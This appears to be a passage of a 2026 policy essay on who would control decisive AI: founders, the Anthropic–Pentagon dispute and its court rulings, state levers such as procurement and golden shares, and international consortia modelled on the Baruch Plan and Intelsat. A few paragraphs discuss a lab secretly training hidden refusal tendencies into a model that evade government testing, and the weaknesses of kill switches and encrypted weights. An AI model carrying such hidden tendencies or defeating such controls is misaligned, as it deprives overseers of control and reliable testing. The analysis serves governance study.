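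These are real advantages, but supporters of founders sometimes use "accountable" to mean only that everyone knows whom to blame. Voters can replace a president they blame, but shareholders, staff and users cannot replace Musk. Freedom from investors also protects bad decisions as much as brave ones, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg has yet used it to pause AI development at great cost. The pension investor Railpen argues in its *Pre-Declaration* (2026) that research shows any early benefits of dual-class shares fade rapidly.

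When one person controls a company, the outcome also depends on his moods, his health and the people he listens to. Musk and Trump were friends in early 2025, were feuding publicly by June and later reconciled. A committee would have prevented some of that volatility. It might also have produced a dull compromise, which is a drawback when designing a rocket but usually not when deciding whether to use a weapon.

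Succession is a worse problem. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, members of his family and certain related entities. Meta tells investors that when Zuckerberg dies, his shares will go to whomever he has chosen. Altman testified in 2026 that when the founders asked Musk in 2017 what would happen to his control of OpenAI if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, so his account warrants some caution. But a controlling stake normally passes to heirs. An heir would lack the founder's record and experience, which removes much of the case for trusting a known person.

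On this evidence, a committee is the safer controller if its members have real power and do not all depend on the chief executive. For an ordinary business, the advantages of a founder may well outweigh the risks, because a bad decision there costs investors money and loses customers to competitors. But if a company had a decisive advantage, no competitor could correct its founder's mistakes.

### Could a founder do without the state?

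For now, every founder depends on governments. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and American officials decide which countries may buy them. Data centers need electricity and building permits. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county gave it a permit in July 2025. SpaceX also needs federal licenses to launch rockets and use radio frequencies.

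SpaceX has unusual leverage over the US government in return. When Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump suggested canceling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then backed down within hours. Officials who reviewed the contracts afterward reportedly concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. The government's dependence on SpaceX has since grown. By August 2026, SpaceX had more than $6 billion in multiyear government contracts for Starshield, the military version of Starlink, according to XTB. Starlink's subscribers had doubled in a year to 12 million.

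XTB also describes a project by SpaceX and Nvidia to put powerful AI computers in orbit. The computers would need no local permits or connection to a power grid, and police could not reach them to switch them off. They would still need chips from Taiwan, launches that the government can forbid, and ground stations on some country's territory.

A founder is therefore unlikely to take sole control in open defiance of the US government during the next few years. Musk would have the best chance of resisting the government, because he owns rockets and a communications network that armies use, but xAI is not among the three companies that Cotra describes as roughly tied for the lead. Google is among them, but its control is the least concentrated of the three companies in this section, because its two founders must agree and it has a hired chief executive.

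A founder is more likely to gain such power if the government helps or tolerates it. A president who relied on one company's AI might let its owner set the model's values in return for loyal service. Trump and Musk, for example, each had something to offer the other in 2025. Officials who wanted to limit the founder's power would have to use their control over chips, permits and contracts early, because a company whose AI could design chips and run factories would need much less from the government.

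## Shared control between state and company: Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on the military's use of its AI, and Anthropic refused. Their dispute is the best evidence so far of how a private company and the state share control of AI that the company makes and the state uses. The Pentagon had to defend itself in two courts and lost in one of them, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can overrule a company without a judge's approval.

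### From a contract to an ultimatum

The two sides agree on most of what happened before the lawsuits, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI won similar contracts that summer.

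The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. Officers could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In the fall of 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on killing without human supervision and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an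 "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested he had misunderstood, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to that use.

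On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflict, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

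About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

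### Two courts and two laws

Each law has its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9.

| | 2010 law on national security systems | 2018 law on federal supply chains |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| While the case continued | Judge blocked the designation on March 26 | Judges left the designation in force on April 8 |
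| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2–1, September 25 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. Hegseth's announcement had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the Pentagon's written justification, dated three days later, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had given Anthropic no fair chance to respond. The 2010 law is about sabotage, and she saw no reason to suspect that a supplier that openly insisted on its terms would secretly damage its product. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

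Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic, but she found this hard to reconcile with Michael's email and later talks about using Anthropic's newest model.

The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. When they declined to suspend the designation in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing military AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it denies the government a function, even without bad intentions. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the two judges took "manipulate"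 to mean arranging or controlling something skillfully.

They also rejected the free speech claim. In their view, the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favored regulating AI. They considered any failure to warn Anthropic beforehand harmless, since the company saw the Pentagon's reasons on March 19 and replied, and Hegseth turned down its appeal in June.

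Formally, both rulings can stand. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. But the courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and a higher court may have to settle that.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only subversive and deceptive acts, because it ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. That warning matters even if the majority read the statute correctly. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, also fears that the government could now use the law to coerce suppliers.

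On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and leaves an American company with less protection than alleged foreign terrorist groups get (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing, since it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work.

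### How a maker keeps its hold on a model

Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The evidence did not support him. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to a classified system, the company cannot access, alter or shut down that copy. The government later said that such interference had never been its real concern.

Its lawyers then turned to the next version of Claude. Nobody can patch Claude like an ordinary program, so Anthropic trains a new model to replace the old one, and that training determines what the new model will refuse. The Pentagon could avoid this influence by keeping the old copy, but that copy would soon be obsolete. Katsas wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic could shape the military's AI without a remote switch because the military kept needing better models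 from it.

Lin accepted the same technical facts but reasoned that every AI supplier trains the next version of its models, so this power could not make Anthropic riskier than its competitors. At the hearing in Washington, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but that description fits OpenAI's and Google's models just as well.

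If both courts are right about the technology, a signed contract gives the Pentagon less control than it seems to. A company could agree to all lawful uses and still train its next model to avoid some of them. In the California case, government lawyers said they feared such secret changes whatever rights the contract gave the government. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before using it, which should reveal ordinary refusals, but they would have more trouble finding a tendency the company had deliberately hidden.

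This influence would be greatest during a fast takeoff, when the company could demand almost anything in return for an update. To stop depending on the company, the government would need inspectors inside the training process or its own lab. Either would bring the arrangement close to a single national project.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that voters elect the president and Congress but not Amodei. A company that forbids two uses today might forbid a third in the middle of a war that its staff oppose. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. A ship's captain under drone attack could not wait for them to answer.

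Musk's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea shows that this danger is real. Even if a supplier has good reasons to refuse, an army cannot plan operations without knowing when it will do so. The appeals judges agreed that balancing such risks is up to the president and the secretary.

Anthropic's strongest argument is that it had stated its limits openly, while sabotage takes a customer by surprise. The Pentagon had worked under these terms for about two years and praised the results, and it could have bought a different model. If the government can label a supplier a security threat for declining a sale, other companies will learn to hide their doubts about a product, and the military will know less about what it is buying.

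A contract that allows any lawful use also places few limits on the government, which can interpret the law in secret and writes some of the rules itself. The Bush administration began wiretapping without warrants on the basis of one lawyer's opinion, and the Pentagon can change its own directive on autonomous weapons.

The government's argument justifies ending the contract, which Anthropic had offered to help with, but not Hegseth's attempt to take away the company's other customers. The hardest question is what to do about contractors, because the Pentagon may not know where they have built Claude into their own systems. The appeals judges accepted that checking every possible use would cause delay and expense, so Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break.

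Congress could resolve much of this dispute by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. Elected officials would then set the limits, which would apply to every supplier. A company's own restrictions last only as long as its leaders keep them, and they don't stop the military from using a competitor's model.

### What the other labs accepted

Several competitors were willing to supply the Pentagon on broader terms. In February 2026 xAI agreed to let the military use Grok in classified systems for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. That agreement also allowed all lawful purposes, but it referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. After an outcry, OpenAI added wording against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the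 deal.

OpenAI also kept some technical control. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety filters, and employees with security clearances would stay involved. These safeguards could give OpenAI more practical power than Anthropic had, since Anthropic relied on a contract it could not enforce, though Amodei dismissed them in a leaked memo as "safety theater". Under the appeals court's reading of "manipulate", a filter that blocks an officer's request could also count as a supply chain risk, although OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had signed the clause the Pentagon wanted.

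In April, Google reportedly agreed to let the military use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly says the military should not use the AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions, so this language is closer to advice than to a limit.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Other companies took over the work. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Hegseth was therefore describing real competition when he told Amodei that he had other suppliers who would never claim a veto.

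### The state's other tools

The **Defense Production Act** of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and fill them ahead of other orders. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors produce ventilators. But federal rules let a company turn down an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale or wants something the company does not supply.

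Anthropic could argue that its usage limits are regular terms. The government could answer that it wants the same model with one paragraph deleted from the contract. That answer would fail if the model itself refused the work, because Anthropic would have to train a product it had never sold. Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so no court has ruled on it.

President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from Congress or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered granting a power to seize factories in labor disputes but decided against it. After the ruling, the mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for seven weeks.

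The decision does not prevent Congress from authorizing a seizure. The government would still have to pay a fair price, which is a serious obstacle with a company as valuable as Anthropic, and it could not make the researchers stay.

The steel case is less useful against a president who merely stops buying a company's products. Anthropic relied on it to argue that Trump had no authority to order agencies to drop Claude, and Lin rejected that claim. She still ruled against the agencies, because the order was retaliation and denied Anthropic due process.

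**Procurement.** Losing $200 million over two years would hardly matter to a company of Anthropic's size, but exclusion from other companies' work could hurt it far more. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation. Government lawyers replied that Anthropic's valuation had risen anyway, but Lin attributed this to her order blocking the measures.

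The government could restrict foreign sales of AI models the way it restricts sales of advanced chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued controls on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew them that May, before companies had to comply. Such rules can deprive a lab of foreign customers, but they do not govern how it trains its models.

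**Public ownership.** Like Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders has floated public stakes in AI companies. How much control a stake brings depends on the rights attached to it. In August 2025 the U.S. government acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, but it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad.

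A golden share in an AI company could give the government a veto over the release of new models or the rules they learn in training. A large ordinary stake in Anthropic would give it less power, because the founders' one share outvotes all the others on general matters. Any stake that pays dividends also creates a conflict of interest, since the government would lose money by delaying a dangerous product.

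Some analysts call the combined use of these tools "soft nationalization". The company keeps its owners and managers, but the government uses contracts, licenses, security clearances and threats to steer more and more of what they do. No single step looks like a seizure, so a court may never review the arrangement as a whole.

### What companies can do in return

A company's simplest defense is to stop selling to the military. Anthropic gave up its military business rather than drop the two limits. But withdrawing does not prevent the military from using AI in ways the company opposes, as Google found after Project Maven. Leaving the United States would be much harder, because a lab would have to move its staff and data centers and would still need chips whose export the US government controls.

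Anthropic won a temporary order in California 17 days after it sued. Employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google supported it in a personal capacity, as did 149 former judges and a group of former secretaries of the armed services. Clearinghouse's copy of the docket lists only one outside brief for the government. The California order and the outside support were not enough in Washington, and the appeals could take years. In a fast takeoff, a lab might win its case too late for the ruling to matter.

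Companies also try to influence who writes the rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a larger political group that opposes strict state regulation. Such spending could affect what Congress does about military AI, but it gives wealthy companies influence that ordinary voters lack.

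The AI accord of September 29, 2026 leaves companies freer than a law would, because it is voluntary and each company decides whether to keep to it.

A company's best protection is to have something the government needs. On April 7, less than six weeks after Trump's ban, Anthropic announced that it would make its new model, Mythos, available for defending computer systems. Ten days later, Amodei had what the company called productive talks at the White House. Around the same time, while the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was too risky to use, news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos.

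This protection weakens when competitors catch up. It would be far stronger if one lab pulled well ahead. The government would then have more reason to give in to that lab, but also more reason to seize it.

### Who holds which kind of control

| | Who holds it | What the other side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Founders and shareholders | The state can buy a stake, but it needs special rights to have much say |
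| Weights and chips | The military or its cloud provider for delivered copies, and the company for its newest models | The company can withhold the next version |
| Values and rules | The company, through training | The state can test a model and reject it |
| Command | Officers | The company can set terms in advance, but may be unable to enforce them |

The officers would probably win a dispute lasting a day, because they have a working copy of the AI that the company cannot switch off. The company would be in a stronger position in a dispute lasting a year, because the military needs the next version. But the state can replace a stubborn supplier as long as other labs are nearly as good. So in late 2026 the Pentagon has more control over how the military uses AI, and the companies have more control over what the AI is like.

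This division gives the public some protection. A president who wanted to use AI against his opponents would need a model that did not refuse and a company willing to keep improving it. But the protection depends on several companies being willing to refuse, and after February 2026 they all knew how much refusing could hurt them.

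## Multinational consortia: the Baruch Plan, CERN, Intelsat and proposals for AI

If a consortium of states developed transformative AI, its member governments would restrain one another. This could work better than a company's refusal to cooperate, because a president can replace Anthropic with another supplier but cannot easily do without the countries that make the chips.

The United States proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, while it was the only country with the bomb. This was the most serious attempt so far to put a decisive technology under shared control.

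### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, led the panel that did most of the work, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published that March, rejected a treaty that would only ban bombs and provide for inspections. A reactor can serve a power station or a weapons program, so inspectors would have to guess what its owner intended. The report instead proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Any such plant outside the authority would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government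 that seized the ones on its territory would alert the other countries, which would still have theirs.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch weakened the provision on mine ownership and added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones only after the control system was working. The original report had also let it keep its bombs during a transition.

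Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its main advantage over the Red Army before anyone could inspect Soviet plants.

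In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's main points by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council, and by 1948 the talks had deadlocked.

Baruch deserves some of the blame for the plan's failure. Acheson thought the clause on punishment added nothing and would drive the Soviets away. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the veto rules were. But Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb program in August 1945, and he would probably have rejected the original report too. Truman was also unwilling to disarm first, and told Baruch not to give up the bombs while other countries could still arm.

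An AI consortium would face the same problem. If Chinese labs had to stop training before American ones joined, China would be taking the risk that the Soviet Union refused to take. Spreading the facilities among countries would also help less than it would have in 1946, because a government that seized a data center with a working model could use the model immediately, whereas one that seized a reactor would have needed months to make a bomb.

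### Two consortia that worked

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in 1954 with 12 member states. Each member state has one vote in its council, although richer countries pay more. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Bulgaria. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, so a country that is outvoted gives up little.

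Even at CERN, where each country has one vote, countries that pay more have more influence. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's biggest machine. Germany and Britain withheld their approval until the host countries, France and Switzerland, agreed to pay extra, and the council approved the project in December.

Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, gave more votes to countries that used it more. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes its history. In the early 1960s the United States had a large enough technological lead to build a network alone. But it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and the telephone company AT&T was planning a system that would mainly have served rich ones. The United States negotiated with a few allies and kept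 the UN out, because it feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote each.

The Intelsat talks took only two years. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the United States had 60.1 percent of the votes, based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Its share would shrink as other countries joined, but it could not fall below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. On a few of these, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it.

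The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and transferred management from an American company to Intelsat. Forethought explains that the United States had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, and accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions, especially what kind of satellite to build.

The United States also had power that did not depend on votes, since its allies had no rockets able to launch such satellites. When France and West Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the Americans would launch it only if its owners agreed not to use it commercially. The Europeans then developed the Ariane rocket so that they could launch satellites without American permission.

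### How a voting rule decides who controls

Suppose five countries own an AI project, and a proposal needs more than half of the votes to pass. Country A has 52 percent of the shares at first and 40 percent later. A member's vote matters only when it changes the result. The other four members can split between yes and no in 16 ways, and the last three columns show how many of these leave the decision to that member.

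| Member | Share at first | Share later | Decides with one vote each | Decides with votes by first share | Decides with votes by later share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52% | 40% | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| B | 20% | 25% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 12% | 15% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 10% | 12% | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 6% | 8% | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If each of the five countries has one vote, any three of the others can overrule A. If votes are allocated by share, A's 52 percent gives it complete control. With 40 percent, A would need the support of only one of B, C or D, and those three could defeat it only by all voting together. B would then have no more influence than D despite having twice as many votes, and E's votes would never affect the outcome.

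Now suppose that important decisions need two-thirds of the votes and that the members have their original shares. A cannot pass these decisions alone, but it can block them, because the others have only 48 percent of the votes. The result of a deadlock then depends on whether training continues by default. If training continues until two-thirds vote to stop it, A can keep it going alone. If every training run needs fresh approval, members who want to stop have the advantage.

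### Three proposals for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), the oldest and most ambitious of the main proposals, calls for a single facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership among the US government, its allies and leading companies. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) adapts the Intelsat model, with the caveat that many of the details are likely to be wrong.

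| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | The US, democratic allies and companies, without China | Nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join later |
| Who holds the weights | One isolated facility in a neutral country such as Singapore | The project, in US data centers guarded by US security agencies, and possibly licensed bodies in allied countries | Each founder has part of the encrypted weights |
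| How members decide | No voting rule | The US government decides after informing or consulting the others | A majority of votes, with 52% for the US. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders |
| How others are kept from racing | Members ban large training runs elsewhere and restrict chips | Chipmakers sell their best chips first, or only, to the project | Members ban outside frontier training. Other countries get benefits if they comply and lose AI trade if they don't |

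MAGIC follows the Acheson–Lilienthal report in making every rival project illegal. It suggested limiting outside training to 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Forethought's limit, at 10²⁷, is a thousand times higher. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms make any such limit less effective, so it would have to fall over time. They leave aside whether governments would accept the ban. The proposal also lacks a voting rule, which is a more serious gap because that rule would determine who controlled the only advanced AI in the world.

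Belfield is much more cautious about what the United States would accept. He compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and get access in tiers. The allies would have no formal say, because he thinks voting would risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted. They could object, or leave and take their money, researchers and chipmaking equipment with them. He ranks this arrangement above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

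Under Belfield's plan, the US president would still be in control. The allies would mainly be observers, but their presence might make a rival less afraid of a surprise attack, because the president would have to hide it from several other governments. The allies' threat to leave would weaken with time. Belfield admits that East Asian allies depend on the United States for defense, and a project that already had enough chips might no longer need those allies.

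Forethought's proposal would give the allies more power, but over fewer decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which Forethought expects would make the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Six of the nine founding countries would have to agree to major decisions, such as which values the AI learns and when to deploy it. Six would also have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches.

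The United States would have 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would have 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, and 23 percent would be for sale. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and those shares were left out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. That is just over two-thirds, so only the requirement for six founders would stop it from making major decisions alone. The draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits that requirement.

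The physical safeguards have weaknesses too. A model's weights must be decrypted and brought together for it to run, so the host of a working data center might seize a usable copy and disable the switch. If each founder could use the switches alone, any one of them could shut down the project over an unrelated dispute.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Governments are negotiating over rules and testing, not joint ownership. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

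On November 9 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions.

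The companies promised to be able to shut down their models even during training and internal use, stages that a power to block releases might not cover. They also agreed to support independent testing "where appropriate", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The French safety group CeSIA said that the declaration lacks effective enforcement.

Two weeks later, in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies building AI must be accountable too (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to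 set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

At the UN's main annual gathering, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI in 2026, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But the United States and China, which have the leading labs, have not committed to shared oversight. The American accord of September relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026), and China has proposed its own AI cooperation body. Both countries have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block UN enforcement, as the Soviet Union could in 1946.

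The Paris signatories could still be useful to a later consortium. Forethought recommends that some democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States, and its list of founders includes Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment that advanced chip factories need, but so far the signatories have not threatened to withhold it or offered to pool their money.

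### Would the members restrain one another?

The best argument for a consortium is that its members, each fearing domination by the others, would insist on checks that a single government might not impose on itself. Forethought adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is less likely to support a dictatorship than one leader chosen at random. A president who wanted to turn the AI on domestic opponents would have to get past foreign officials he could not dismiss.

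A consortium would also have more legitimacy than one country, but perhaps not much more. The nine founding members in Forethought's proposal have less than a tenth of the world's people, and its author concedes that the membership is unjust to most of the rest. Adding China and large developing countries would make the project more representative and reduce the danger of a race. It would also bring in governments that disagree about what the AI should value, and make secrets harder to keep.

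Those disagreements could cause deadlock. CERN could wait six months for Germany and Britain, but an AI project might have to respond to a cyberattack within hours. Delay does less harm, and may even help, when members are deciding whether to train a more powerful model, provided that nobody outside the project is catching up. A sensible treaty would let a few officials act quickly in defense while making new training runs hard to approve.

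Control by the host country is a bigger danger, and the Manhattan Project is a precedent. In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed that neither country would use the atomic bomb against others without the other's consent. Britain sent scientists to help build it and formally consented to its use against Japan. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off nearly all sharing of atomic secrets. Britain gave up its right of consent in January 1948, when it had no bombs or plants of its own with which to resist and needed American aid.

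Allies that depended on an American AI project could be in the same position. Intelsat's members gained power over time because their technology caught up, but in a fast takeoff, allies would fall further behind and lose power. Forethought's draft treaty would give members until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever came first, to agree on permanent arrangements. By then the United States might have a decisive advantage and little reason to bargain. The members should settle these arrangements before AGI, while the United States still needs their chips and researchers.

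A consortium that worked would create a different danger. If every other frontier lab had to stop, nobody could compete with the project or expose its mistakes by building something better. A small group that gained control of it from inside would face no rival with comparable AI. MAGIC would make this risk global, because it would also prevent every country outside the project from developing advanced AI.

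A well-designed consortium would probably be safer than a single American project, as long as the allies had real votes and could physically prevent the host from taking over. It is harder to say whether it would be safer than several competing labs under outside inspection. The consortium would have more time to make its AI safe, but if there were several labs and one went wrong, the others could resist it. Allowing a few inspected labs to remain slightly behind the consortium would preserve some of that protection but shorten the consortium's lead.

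## What the candidates say they would do with a decisive lead

In their plans, charters and essays, the governments and companies closest to transformative AI write mostly about how to get ahead, and give only a few sentences to what they would do after that. They have published nothing as specific as Forethought's draft treaty for a consortium, which sets a date by which the members must settle who keeps control.

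### The two governments

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In it, Trump calls for the United States to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." The plan offers Americans a new golden age. Allies could buy American chips, models and software, while adversaries would lose access to the best chips. The administration did not explain what the United States would owe other countries if it won.

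Later American statements are consistent with this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". That November Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI to speed up research, and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan three days after the American one. It gives the UN the main role in governing AI and promises to help poorer countries develop the technology. Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, probably based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn.

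China's offer is more generous, but China made it while behind. A country in second place benefits from any rule that makes the leader share, so it would make this offer whether or not it meant to share its own lead later. At home, Xi has sounded more like Trump. He told the Politburo in 2018 that AI was a strategic technology for gaining the initiative in global competition. The Chinese plan also stresses national sovereignty, which would leave the Party free to use AI on Chinese citizens as it liked.

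### The company leaders

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safer project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

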